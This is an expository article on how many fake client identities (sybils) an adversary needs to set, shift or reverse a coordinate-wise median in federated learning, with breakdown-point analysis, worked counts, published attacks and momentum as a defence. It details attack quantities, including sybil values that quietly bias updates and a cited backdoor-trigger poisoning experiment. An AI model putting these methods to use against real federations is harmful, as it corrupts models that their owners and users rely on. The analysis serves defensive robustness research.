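# How many fake identities it takes to control a coordinate-wise median in federated learning

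## Federated learning, the median and fake identities

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without collecting that data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server never sees the data behind a change, so it has no direct way to check whether the client computed it honestly. One standard precaution is to combine the changes with a median instead of an average, because a few extreme values barely move a median. This works only while honest clients outnumber malicious ones, so it may fail if one person can register as a hundred clients.

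### One round of training

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. In federated learning, this happens in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to the clients. Each client runs some training steps on its own data and sends back a client update, a vector that records how much each parameter changed. (In some variants, the client sends a gradient instead, and the server works out the step.) The server then aggregates the updates, combining them into one vector, applies that vector to the model and starts the next round.

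Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-silo federations, where a few organisations each bring a large dataset, from cross-device federations, where many phones or similar devices each bring a little data. Their cross-device example is query suggestions in Google's keyboard. Size matters for fake identities because three hospitals that sign a contract know who the other two are, whereas the operator of a server with millions of phones can't tell who or what is behind each connection without a further check.

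Federated learning usually aggregates clients' updates by averaging them. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, write the standard rule as a weighted sum, in which each update counts in proportion to the client's share of the training data. A well-known weakness of averages is that a single extreme value can move them arbitrarily far.

Suppose five clients send 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for some parameter. The mean is 4, and so is the median, the middle value when the five are put in order. If the client that sent 6 sends 1,006 instead, the mean rises to 204 but the median stays at 4. If the client that sent 2 had sent 1,006 instead, the median would have moved to 5, and no larger number would have moved it further. The client that sent 6 can also choose the mean if it knows that the other four values add up to 14. To make the mean −100, it sends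 −514.

### The coordinate-wise median

A real update has a great many entries, and there is no single obvious way to put vectors in order. The coordinate-wise median avoids the problem by treating each parameter separately. For updates $x^1, \dots, x^n$ from n clients, the output is the vector g whose k-th entry is

$$g_k = \mathrm{med}\{x^1_k, \dots, x^n_k\},$$

where med is the ordinary median of a list of numbers. Here it is with three clients and two parameters:

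| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1 | 5 |
| Client B | 2 | 9 |
| Client C | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 5 |

Client B supplied the 2 and client A supplied the 5, but no client sent (2, 5). With three parameters, the median can leave the model unchanged even though every client's training raised a parameter. If the clients send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), for example, the mean is (1, 1, 1) but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0).

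A plain median does not weight clients by how much data they have, so a client with no training examples counts as much as one with ten thousand. The median is also taken separately for each parameter. The honest values may lie close together on one parameter and far apart on another, so the same group of malicious clients can have very different effects on the two.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed an algorithm in which, each round, the server broadcasts the model's parameters, normal machines return gradients, and faulty machines return arbitrary values. The server then takes a step along the coordinate-wise median of what it receives. They proved bounds on the resulting error, which grow with the fraction of faulty machines. They assumed that every machine holds the same amount of data, all from one common distribution, and took the faulty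 fraction as given. Both assumptions are reasonable for machines in a data centre, but both may fail in an open federation.

### Breakdown, Byzantine clients and the honest majority

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, which is roughly the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from where it should be. Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis and defined it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he explained that he deliberately kept the definition asymptotic (a statement about the limit of very large samples) and never felt the need for a general finite-sample version, because different problems call for different ones.

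Counting identities requires a version of the breakdown point for finite samples, and David Donoho and Peter Huber popularised one in 1983. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines it as k/n, where n is the number of values in the sample and k is the smallest number of them whose replacement can send the estimate beyond any bound. For the mean, k is 1. For the median, k is (n + 1)/2, rounded down if necessary, so three of five values must be replaced. No estimator that shifts along with its data can have a higher breakdown point, because if someone moves half of a dataset up by a million, the numbers don't show which half was moved.

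That version replaces good values with bad ones. Another version keeps the good values and adds bad ones, and its breakdown point is the smallest number of added values needed to break the estimate, divided by the new total. With h honest values, a single addition breaks the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/(h + 1), while the median's is 1/2 (Liu, Zuo and Wang, 2016, *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*). Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, showed that the two versions agree in the limit whenever the limits exist.

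The mix-up matters, though, to an attacker who needs to know how many malicious clients to use. With 100 honest clients, Serfling's formulas imply that the median breaks when the adversary compromises 50 of them or adds 100 new ones. The corrupt fraction is one half in both cases, but adding clients requires twice as many malicious ones.

Let h be the number of honest clients in a round, s the number of sybils (fake clients), and n = h + s the total. The sybil ratio is s/h, and the corrupt fraction is s/n. With 50 sybils and 100 honest clients, the sybil ratio is 0.5 and the corrupt fraction is one third.

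A breakdown point also describes only the worst kind of failure. If an attacker adds four values of 1,000 to the honest values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the median moves from 4, the middle of the honest range, to 6, its upper edge. The median has not broken down, because no choice of four values could push it above 6 or below 2.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem using different terms. A Byzantine client is one that can send anything. The term comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on reaching agreement when some participants are treacherous. It covers broken hardware as well as malice, but proofs have to allow for the worst case. Yin and colleagues assume that Byzantine machines know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and can collude. The median's protection depends on an honest majority, which means that fewer than half of the clients in the aggregation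 are Byzantine.

Fung and colleagues observe that the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all need an explicit bound on the number of Byzantine clients. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, and Multi-Krum discards the updates that lie farthest from their neighbours. An adversary who can create clients at will can exceed whatever bound these defences are given.

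### The sybil attack

A sybil is one of several identities that a single adversary runs and that the system counts as separate participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard account, examined peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files and run tasks for one another. Such systems protect themselves by redundancy. If five machines hold copies of a file, one bad machine does little harm, provided that the five identities really belong to five different machines.

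Douceur separates entities, which are the actual machines, from identities, which are all that machines can see of each other across a network. An honest entity presents one identity, but a faulty one may also present any number of counterfeits. He assumes that every message arrives within a bounded time, that no entity can block another, and that public-key cryptography works. These generous assumptions make his negative result stronger, because conditions on real networks are worse.

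Without a trusted authority, a machine can test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for. The test is a task that one entity could not do alone under several identities, such as solving many computational puzzles at once or storing a large amount of incompressible data. However, a machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If the tests do not all run at the same time, one machine can reuse the same resources to pass them one after another and claim an unlimited number of identities.

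Vouching does not solve the problem either. If q accepted identities are enough to admit a newcomer, then q colluding machines can admit as many fake identities as they like. And if the honest machines do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different fake identity to each group of q honest machines and have every one vouched for.

Avoiding these results would require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that they all test each other simultaneously, and that an identity need more vouchers than there are faulty entities in the whole system. For a large system, Douceur calls these conditions "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements". He concludes that sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*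 points out that he does not say how such an authority would ensure that each entity gets only one identity, and adds that in practice this takes a manual or in-person procedure.

Douceur also gives a rule of thumb that a system able to tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities if each of them can present g identities. For a median, φ is one half, so with ten identities per attacker the limit is one machine in twenty. The rule is cautious because the fake identities also increase the total number of identities. Ten honest machines and one attacker with ten identities make an even split, so the exact limit is one machine in eleven.

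Douceur's result holds where no central authority vouches for identities. It therefore applies to federated learning, despite the central server, when that server only collects updates. Like the local machine in his argument, such a server receives messages from identities across a network. Fung and colleagues point out that a system that lets clients join and leave is open to an adversary who joins under many names. They grant that CAPTCHAs or device-specific keys could keep sybils out, but assume that the federation has no such checks or that the adversary can get round them. That assumption is much harder to defend where an organiser admits each member by name, as a consortium of hospitals would.

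In an open federation, a sybil may also take less work to run than an honest client. It needs no data or training, because the server receives only a vector, which the adversary can make up. Extra sybils don't give the adversary extra information. In the threat model of Fung and colleagues, they all receive the same global model, and none has access to an individual honest update. That adversary has much less information than the all-knowing Byzantine machines of Yin and colleagues, which matters whenever an attack depends on where the honest values lie.

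### Three adversaries, three kinds of control

The server's median depends only on the values it receives, but who sent them greatly affects the resources an attack requires and what could stop it.

An adversary who creates identities adds malicious values and leaves the honest ones in place. It must register and maintain a client for each identity, and identity checks work by making this harder. An adversary who takes over real devices, for instance with malware, removes an honest value each time it gains a malicious one. It therefore needs fewer clients, but each must be a device that somebody owns, and a compromised phone will pass a check that confirms it is a genuine phone. A coalition of real participants consists of separate people or firms, each with one legitimate identity, who agree on what to send. A perfect identity authority would admit all of them. All three kinds of adversary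 can control Byzantine clients, but only the one who creates identities is a sybil attacker in Douceur's sense.

"Control" of the median is an equally loose term, with at least three possible meanings. The adversary may be able to set the output to any value. It may be able to push the output a chosen distance from the honest median, which can be enough to spoil a model if repeated over many rounds. Or it may be able to reverse the output's sign, so that a parameter that honest training would have raised goes down instead.

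Shifting the median, reversing its sign and setting it to any chosen value can take very different numbers of fake identities, or sybils. Suppose the honest clients send −4, −1, 2, 3 and 5, with a median of 2, and the server averages the two middle values when the count is even. One sybil with a very low value lowers the median to 0.5. Two lower it to −1, reversing its sign. Setting it to any chosen value takes five, because with four the lowest reachable value is still the honest −4. If all five honest values had been positive, reversing the sign would also have taken five sybils.

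## How many identities it takes to set the median outright

An adversary can set a parameter's median to any value if it has one more sybil than there are honest clients. An equal number is sometimes enough, depending on how the server computes the median of an even number of values. Both results follow from the values' ranks, which are their positions when sorted from lowest to highest.

### Counting by rank

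Suppose that the total number of clients, n, is odd. The median is then the value with rank (n + 1)/2, and (n − 1)/2 values lie on each side of it. For the median to end up above every honest value, all h honest values have to fit into the (n − 1)/2 places below it. Since n = h + s, this means

$$h \le \frac{h+s-1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad s \ge h+1.$$

The same condition holds for pushing the median below every honest value. Because the total is odd, s cannot equal h, so the next smaller attack has h − 1 sybils. With h − 1 or fewer, the median stays within the range of the honest values, whatever the sybils send.

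With h + 1 sybils and h honest clients, the adversary can set the median to any number v by having every sybil send v. The median of the 2h + 1 values is the one with rank h + 1. If k honest values lie below v, the sybils' copies of v occupy ranks k + 1 to k + h + 1. Because k is between 0 and h, these ranks always include h + 1, so the median is exactly v. The adversary doesn't need to know any of the honest values.

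The sybils don't have to send identical values. If h + 1 of them send slightly different numbers, the median lands between their lowest and their highest. The honest clients are now the minority, so the argument that the median stays within the range of the majority's values applies to the sybils instead.

### What a minority can reach

A smaller group of sybils can't take the median out of the honest range, but it can move it around inside. Write the honest values in order as $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(h)}$, and let n still be odd. If all s sybils send something very high, they fill the top places, and the median is the honest value with rank (h + s + 1)/2. If they all send something very low, they fill the bottom s places, and the median is the honest value s ranks further down, at (h − s + 1)/2. The adversary can therefore reach

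$$\left[\,y_{\left(\frac{h-s+1}{2}\right)},\; y_{\left(\frac{h+s+1}{2}\right)}\right]$$

and nothing outside it.

The adversary can also set the median to any point in between by having all the sybils send that point. For any v in the interval, at least (h − s + 1)/2 honest values are no higher than v. Adding the s copies of v brings the count to at least (h + s + 1)/2, which is the median's rank, so the median is no higher than v. Counting from above shows that it is no lower. If the sybils send a target outside the interval, the median lands on the nearer end. So an adversary that can't see the honest updates loses nothing by sending its target, because the median moves as far towards it as s identities allow.

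If the total is even and the server averages the two middle values, each end of the interval is the average of two neighbouring honest values. With honest values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, three sybils can set the median anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5.

### Ties

An even total has two middle values, and conventions differ on how to get a median from them. The lecture notes *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) accept any point between the two, and mention that some definitions use the midpoint and others the smallest such point. The choice usually hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when s = h, because one of the middle values can be honest and the other a sybil's.

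When the median is the midpoint of the two middle values and all h sybils send a value v above the honest ones, rank h belongs to the highest honest value and rank h + 1 to a sybil. The output is $(y_{(h)} + v)/2$, which has no upper limit. To set the output to a target t above the honest range, the sybils must send $2t - y_{(h)}$, so the adversary has to know or guess the highest honest value. Any error in the guess shifts the output by half as much. An adversary who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need this precision, but one who wants to install particular parameters may prefer to add one more sybil.

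If the server takes the lower middle value, the output has rank h, and h sybils can drag a parameter down without limit but can't raise it past the highest honest value. If they send very low values, they fill ranks 1 to h, so the output is one of their values. If they send very high ones, the highest honest value is at rank h and becomes the output. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* notes that only the midpoint is affine equivariant, meaning that it follows the data when someone shifts, rescales or negates all of them. The lower middle value fails for negation because flipping every sign turns it into the upper middle value, which is why the attack works in one direction only.

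*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict deaths in hospital, and added up to fifteen sybils. One of the defences it tested limits every update to the round's median length. The code takes the lower of the two middle lengths, so when ten sybils sent oversized vectors, the limit was still the length of the longest honest update, and the defence held. With fifteen sybils, the median length was a sybil's, and the defence failed. If ten sybils had instead sent updates of length zero, the same convention would have set the limit to zero, and the model would have stopped learning.

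If their coordinate-wise median used the same convention, that could also explain why the model gave every patient the same score when ten sybils all sent the same random vector. The median would have let through large negative values but not large positive ones, and the hidden units in that kind of network output zero when their inputs sum to a negative number.

For honest values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the possible attacks look like this:

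| Sybils | Total clients | Lowest reachable median | Highest reachable median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 5, server takes the midpoint | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| 5, server takes the lower middle value | 10 | no limit | 5 |
| 6 | 11 | no limit | no limit |

To set the median to 100 with five sybils and the midpoint rule, each sybil sends 195, because the average of 5 and 195 is 100. With six, each sends 100.

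With four sybils, the adversary can set the median anywhere between the lowest and highest honest values, and with five it can set the median to any value. How far four sybils can move the median depends on the spread of the honest values, which can't be determined from their ranks. If all five honest clients had sent 3, four sybils could not have moved the median.

### New identities and takeovers

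All these counts assume that the sybils are added to the honest clients. An adversary who takes over existing clients instead needs about half as many, which follows from the two versions of the breakdown point. With 1,000 honest clients at the start, an adversary must either add 1,000 identities or take over 500 clients.

At the start, honest clients outnumber malicious ones by 1,000. Each new sybil reduces that margin by one, while taking over an honest client reduces it by two, because it adds a malicious value and removes an honest one. Serfling proves more generally that replacing k values in a sample breaks an estimate exactly when adding k values to some choice of the remaining ones would break it. For example, taking over 500 of 1,000 clients has the same effect as adding 500 sybils to a federation of 500 honest clients.

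The two methods also mix. If the adversary registers a new identities and takes over r of the H clients that were honest to begin with, it draws level when

$$a + 2r = H,$$

and has a strict majority with one more identity of either kind. After 200 takeovers in a federation of 1,000, for instance, 600 new identities are enough for a tie, with 800 clients on each side.

Below a majority too, compromising an existing client can move the median as far as adding up to two sybils. With honest values 1 to 5, two added sybils can raise the median to 4 at most. If the adversary instead compromises the clients that would have sent 1 and 2, the honest values left are 3, 4 and 5, and the adversary can raise the median to 5, as far as four added sybils could. This takes some luck or inside knowledge, because the compromised clients have to be the ones with low values. Compromising the clients with 4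 and 5 would leave 1, 2 and 3, and the adversary could not raise the median above 3.

Tertulino and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on their ten hospitals. A tie takes ten new identities or five hospitals that turn malicious.

A federation with a fixed number of places is an in-between case. If it has room for 1,000 clients and more than that want to join, each sybil that gets in keeps an honest client out. The adversary then needs only 500 identities for a tie, without taking over anyone's device.

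Published breakdown points for the median can also differ by one client, depending on whether the source reports the most corrupted clients the median can survive or the fewest that can break it. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses the first definition and gives (n − 1)/2 clients out of n, rounded down. Müller, in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*, uses the second and gives (n + 1)/2, also rounded down. For 1,000 clients, the results are 499 and 500.

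### Why "up to 50%" is not a fixed margin

People often say that the median tolerates up to 50% malicious clients. This limit is clear when the set of machines is fixed. Yin and colleagues assume that a certain fraction of a known number of machines is Byzantine. With a thousand machines, the median can then tolerate 499 bad ones, and any further failure has to occur in one of the existing machines.

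In an open federation, the attack itself increases the total. The adversary chooses s, and the corrupt fraction follows from the sybil ratio:

$$\frac{s}{h+s} = \frac{s/h}{1 + s/h}.$$

The sybil ratio is the corrupt fraction divided by one minus that fraction. A corrupt fraction of 20% is a sybil ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one sybil for every four honest clients.

| Sybil ratio (s/h) | Corrupt fraction | Sybils against 1,000 honest clients | Where the adversary can put the median |
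|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 100 | about the 45th to the 55th percentile of honest values |
| 0.25 | 20% | 250 | about the 37.5th to the 62.5th percentile |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 500 | about the 25th to the 75th percentile |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | anywhere, if the server takes the midpoint |
| 2 | 66.7% | 2,000 | anywhere |
| 9 | 90% | 9,000 | anywhere |

The last column shows the reachable interval from before, with ranks converted to percentiles. Its width equals the sybil ratio. For example, if there are half as many sybils as honest clients, the sybils can put the median anywhere in the middle half of the honest values. The corrupt fraction for the same attack is one third, which makes the attack look smaller.

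Percentages also understate how much an attack has grown. Tertulino and colleagues report sybil shares of 17%, 33%, 50% and 60%, which correspond to 2, 5, 10 and 15 sybils alongside ten hospitals. When the share rises by half, from 33% to 50%, the number of sybils doubles from 5 to 10.

The number of honest clients in the round, h, is what protects an open federation. The median "tolerates up to 50%" malicious clients whether h is twenty or a million, but an adversary needs only twenty sybils to match the honest clients in the first case and a million in the second. Each additional honest client means the adversary needs one more identity. How hard it is to create a million identities depends on what the server requires of each one.

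### One set of sybils for every parameter

The counts so far are for a single parameter, but the same counts are enough for a neural network with millions, because each sybil sends a whole vector and so has one vote on every parameter. If h + 1 sybils all send the same vector, the coordinate-wise median is that vector. Tertulino and colleagues used a small network with 4,225 parameters, and eleven sybils would be enough to replace all of them.

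An adversary with a minority of sybils can also set each parameter independently, but only within that parameter's reachable interval. The same sybils can push one parameter to the top of its interval and another to the bottom while leaving a third alone.

Serfling gives the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, the same figures as the ordinary median in any number of dimensions, so its count, like the coordinate-wise median's, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Some other extensions of the median to vectors have much weaker guarantees when there are many parameters. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) studies a multivariate median that moves with the data when the axes are rotated or stretched. With d parameters, its breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1),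 and it can be as high as one third if the data are symmetric. For 4,225 parameters, the guaranteed fraction is 1 in 4,226, which is too small to cover even one fake identity in a federation of ten hospitals. Müller knows of no estimator that moves with the data in this way and has a breakdown point of one half in more than one dimension.

The lecture notes *Some notes on location and scatter functionals* (2005) contain a result that is even worse for large models. Suppose a rule ignores who sent each update, and rotating, stretching or shifting all the updates changes its output in the same way. If there are at most d + 1 updates, where d is the number of parameters, and they lie in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), the rule must return the plain mean. Federations usually have far fewer clients than parameters, so such a rule is no safer than averaging,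 and a single sybil can break it. The result doesn't apply to the coordinate-wise median, which depends on the choice of axes.

Model size does affect what has been proved about accuracy. Yin and colleagues' main theorem for the median requires the Byzantine fraction plus two error terms to stay below one half. One of these terms grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to machines. If a model has far more parameters than there are machines, that term alone normally exceeds one half, so the theorem gives no guarantee even when every machine is honest. The lack of a guarantee doesn't give the adversary a way to attack, but an honest majority alone ensures only that each coordinate of the output stays within the range of honest values, which may be wide.

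### Medians weighted by declared data

A plain median ignores how much data each client has. To account for this, the server can weight each client by the size of its dataset, as federated averaging does. It then sorts the values, adds up the weights from the lowest value upwards, and outputs the value at which the running total reaches half the overall weight.

The server relies on each client to report its own sample size. Tertulino and colleagues point out that, under ordinary averaging, one identity that declares a large sample can dominate the result just as many identities can. Weighting a median by declared size gives it the same weakness. The adversary controls the output once its declared weight exceeds the total honest weight, which a single identity can achieve because it can declare any size.

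Suppose five honest clients hold 100 examples each and send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One sybil falsely claims 501 examples and sends 80. The total weight is 1,001, so the weighted median is the value at which the running total reaches 500.5. The honest clients bring that total only to 500, so the single sybil sets the output to 80. Under a plain median, it could have moved the output from 3 to 3.5 at most.

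The server can limit the damage by counting at most c examples per client. The adversary then needs enough sybils, s, for s × c to exceed the honest total. In one of the splits that Tertulino and colleagues used, the ten hospitals had 546,028 admissions in total, and the largest had 105,576. If each hospital declared all its admissions and the cap were set at the largest hospital's size, six sybils would outweigh all ten hospitals, compared with the eleven that a plain median requires. A lower cap would raise the number of sybils needed, but it would also reduce the weight of the large hospitals, and the purpose of weighting was to give them more influence.

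Checking the declared sizes would stop a sybil with no data from claiming any weight, but hospitals would still have unequal votes. The largest hospital held 19% of the admissions, so an adversary who took it over would control 19% of the weight under a weighted median, compared with 10% of the votes under an unweighted one.

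## How far a minority of identities can move the median

How far a minority of fake identities can move the median depends on how spread out the honest values are. Suppose for now that every honest client draws its data from the same source, so honest updates differ only by chance.

### The bias curve

With many honest clients, s sybils that all send very high values raise the median from the honest clients' 50% quantile, the value that half of them lie below, to the quantile

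$$q = \frac12 + \frac{s}{2h}.$$

If the honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the push is

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12 + \frac{s}{2h}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Plotted against the sybil ratio, this gives a bias curve:

| Sybil ratio (s/h) | Corrupt fraction | Honest quantile reached | Largest push |
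|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 55% | 0.13σ |
| 0.25 | 20% | 62.5% | 0.32σ |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 75% | 0.67σ |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 90% | 1.28σ |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 95% | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 49.7% | 99.5% | 2.58σ |

The median's shift grows almost linearly at first, by about 0.0125σ for each extra sybil per 100 honest clients. It grows faster as the median moves into the tail, where honest values are sparse.

Small pushes are hard to tell from chance. Without an attack, the median of h honest values typically misses the true mean by about 1.25σ/√h, and √h sybils can move it by about the same amount. With 10,000 honest clients, for example, 100 sybils can move the median about as far as chance does. But chance errors vary in direction from round to round and largely cancel out, while sybils can push the same way every time.

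Turning the formula round gives the number of sybils needed for a push of size δ:

$$s = h\left(2\Phi(\delta/\sigma) - 1\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the share of a normal distribution within δ of its mean. That share is 68% for one standard deviation and 95% for two, so pushing the median by σ takes 68 sybils per 100 honest clients, and pushing it by 2σ takes 95.

In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), Peter Huber showed that if the good values follow a normal distribution and the sample is very large, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with its data. When a third of the values are corrupt, every such estimator therefore risks an error of at least 0.67σ.

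Real updates may not be normally distributed, and the number of sybils needed can then be very different. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers clients that send +1 or −1 with equal probability. If 51 of them send +1 and 50 send −1, two sybils are enough to move the median from +1 to −1. Moving it that far, two standard deviations, would take about 96 sybils if the 101 honest values were normally distributed.

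Skewed values cause problems even without an attacker, because their median differs from their mean. In another example, the mean is 1.5 and the median only 1.26, however many clients take part. A further experiment used handwritten digits with very unequal classes, each half as common as the one before. With no attackers, the model trained using the median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes.

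### Reversing a parameter's direction

The sign of a median depends on a majority vote. If p honest clients send a positive value and q a negative one, s sybils that send negative values make the median negative once q + s exceeds p. The adversary only has to make up the honest clients' margin, p − q. For normal values with a positive mean μ, the average margin is

$$h\left(2\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - 1\right),$$

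which is the cost of a push of size μ. If μ is 0.1σ, about 54 of every 100 honest clients send a positive value and 46 a negative one, so 8 sybils are enough to draw level.

The 54–46 split is only an average. With 100 honest clients, chance alone gives the median the wrong sign in about a fifth of rounds. Eight sybils raise that to about half, and it takes about 28 to reverse the sign in 97% of rounds. Chance matters less in larger federations. With 10,000 honest clients, 10 sybils per 100 of them are enough to reverse the sign just as reliably.

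An adversary can stop honest training without knowing which way it is heading. If all the sybils send zero for a parameter, the median is zero unless the honest clients pushing it in one direction outnumber everyone else. The sybils therefore freeze the parameter whenever their number exceeds the difference between the number of honest clients pushing it up and the number pushing it down.

Such narrow margins are common late in training. An honest client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the gradient has a signal μ, which all honest clients share, and noise of size σ. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that the signal approaches zero as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, but the noise remains because the batches are still random. When the signal is weak, an attacker needs about 0.8h·μ/σ sybils. At μ = 0.01σ, one sybil can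 offset the average margin of 125 honest clients.

However, reversing a weak signal moves the model only a limited distance. As the sybils push a parameter away from its best value, the honest gradient normally grows until it balances the push. With a sybil ratio of 0.25, the parameter settles where the mean honest gradient is 0.32σ. The attack therefore limits how close training can get to the minimum, regardless of the number of rounds.

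### Two attacks from 2019

Xie and colleagues designed an attack that exploits a true gradient that is small relative to the noise in workers' gradients. Proofs for robust rules usually bound the distance between the output and the true gradient, but if the true gradient is shorter than that bound, the output can still point the opposite way. They call their method inner product manipulation because it makes the inner product of the output and the true gradient negative, so a small step raises the loss.

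In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier with 25 workers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they replaced the gradients of 12 randomly chosen workers with −ε times the average of the other 13. The coordinate-wise median failed for both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. When ε was zero, training stalled, because with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median for a parameter is zero unless all 13 honest gradients have the same sign. When ε was −10, the false gradients pointed in the right direction and the median still worked.

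Twelve attackers are the largest possible minority against 13 honest workers, a sybil ratio of 0.92. They can pull the median down to the lowest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any noise with standard deviation σ, the attack can reverse the expected output if the signal is below σ/√12, or 0.29σ, on every parameter. For normal noise, the lowest of 13 values lies 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attackers can reverse much stronger signals.

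The median did well in an earlier, much milder test. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40 machines, two of which had false labels. Accuracy was 88.0% without the false labels. With them, it was 76.8% under averaging and 87.2% under the median. Xie and colleagues suggest that false labels probably produce gradients on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancel, whereas an effective attack puts all its values on one side. Even then, two machines out of 40 could not have moved the median much, because they can shift it by at most 0.07σ if the honest values are normally distributed.

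In the other attack, from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the malicious workers don't need to see any honest updates. They first train honestly and use their own results to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. Then they all send the mean plus z standard deviations. The shift is small enough to look like ordinary noise, but it has the same direction in every round.

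To choose z, the attackers work out how many honest workers must lie beyond their value for it to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two are enough. The paper's example uses z = 1.75, the point that 2 in 50 workers exceed. But the two must come from the 26 honest workers, and the point that 2 in 26 exceed is 1.43. The difference hardly matters against a plain median, because a value that overshoots still pulls the median as far as the attackers can move it, but overshooting does matter against rules that discard outliers.

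Baruch and colleagues also measured how much damage a given shift does. They shifted every worker's parameters by z standard deviations and recorded the best accuracy that the model reached, both on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Combining their results with the bias curve gives a rough price for the same damage under a plain median:

| Shift of every parameter | Sybils per 100 honest clients | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
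|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 38 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 68 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 87 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

This estimate of how many fake identities are needed is rough because it assumes normally distributed updates and because these runs used averaging rather than the median. Still, on the harder task, a shift well within the usual spread of honest updates cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

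The experiments did not include the plain median against a minority of attackers. The closest rule tested averages the values nearest to the median. With 20% of 51 workers malicious and z = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45% of its normal value under this rule, compared with 66% under Krum, which picks the single update closest to its neighbours, and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2σ. For normally distributed updates, this attack shifts the rule that averages around the median by about 0.5σ, but could shift a plain median by only 0.32σ. The plain median would probably have done better than that rule but worse than averaging.

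An attacker with a specific goal may need a smaller shift. In another experiment, 12 of 51 workers kept every parameter within 0.2σ of the mean while training the model to misclassify any image with a bright square in one corner. Under the rule that averages around the median, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified 80.7% of the marked images, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%. Sybils can shift a plain median by 0.2σ once there are 16 of them per 100 honest clients.

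### Momentum as a reply

Both attacks stay within the noise of a single round, so an obvious defence is to average over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some use of history is necessary. On some problems, a method never reaches the minimum if shuffling the workers' identities in every round would leave its result unchanged. The coordinate-wise median of single-round gradients is such a method. On these problems, its expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/λ, where δ is the corrupt fraction and λ measures how sharply the loss curves.

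Their remedy is worker momentum. Each honest client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}.$$

Here g_t is the gradient in round t, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how long past gradients affect the running average. Averaging partly cancels random noise but preserves a steady signal. If the signal stays constant, the standard deviation eventually falls by a factor of √((1+β)/(1−β)), which is about 4.4 for β = 0.9 and 14 for β = 0.99. The largest shift the sybils can cause shrinks by the same factor. To match a signal that was 0.1σ before averaging, the number of sybils needed per 100 honest clients rises from 8 without averaging to 34 with β = 0.9 and 84 with β = 0.99.

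These gains depend on honest clients participating repeatedly and on the signal changing slowly relative to the length of the memory. Momentum does not constrain the sybils, which can fabricate a momentum vector as easily as a gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same workers stay malicious throughout, and suggest that the organiser register all participants in advance to keep sybils out.

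One group of researchers tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, using 5 attackers for Baruch and colleagues' attack and 11 for Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule they tried, including the coordinate-wise median. The best was their own rule, centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's output.

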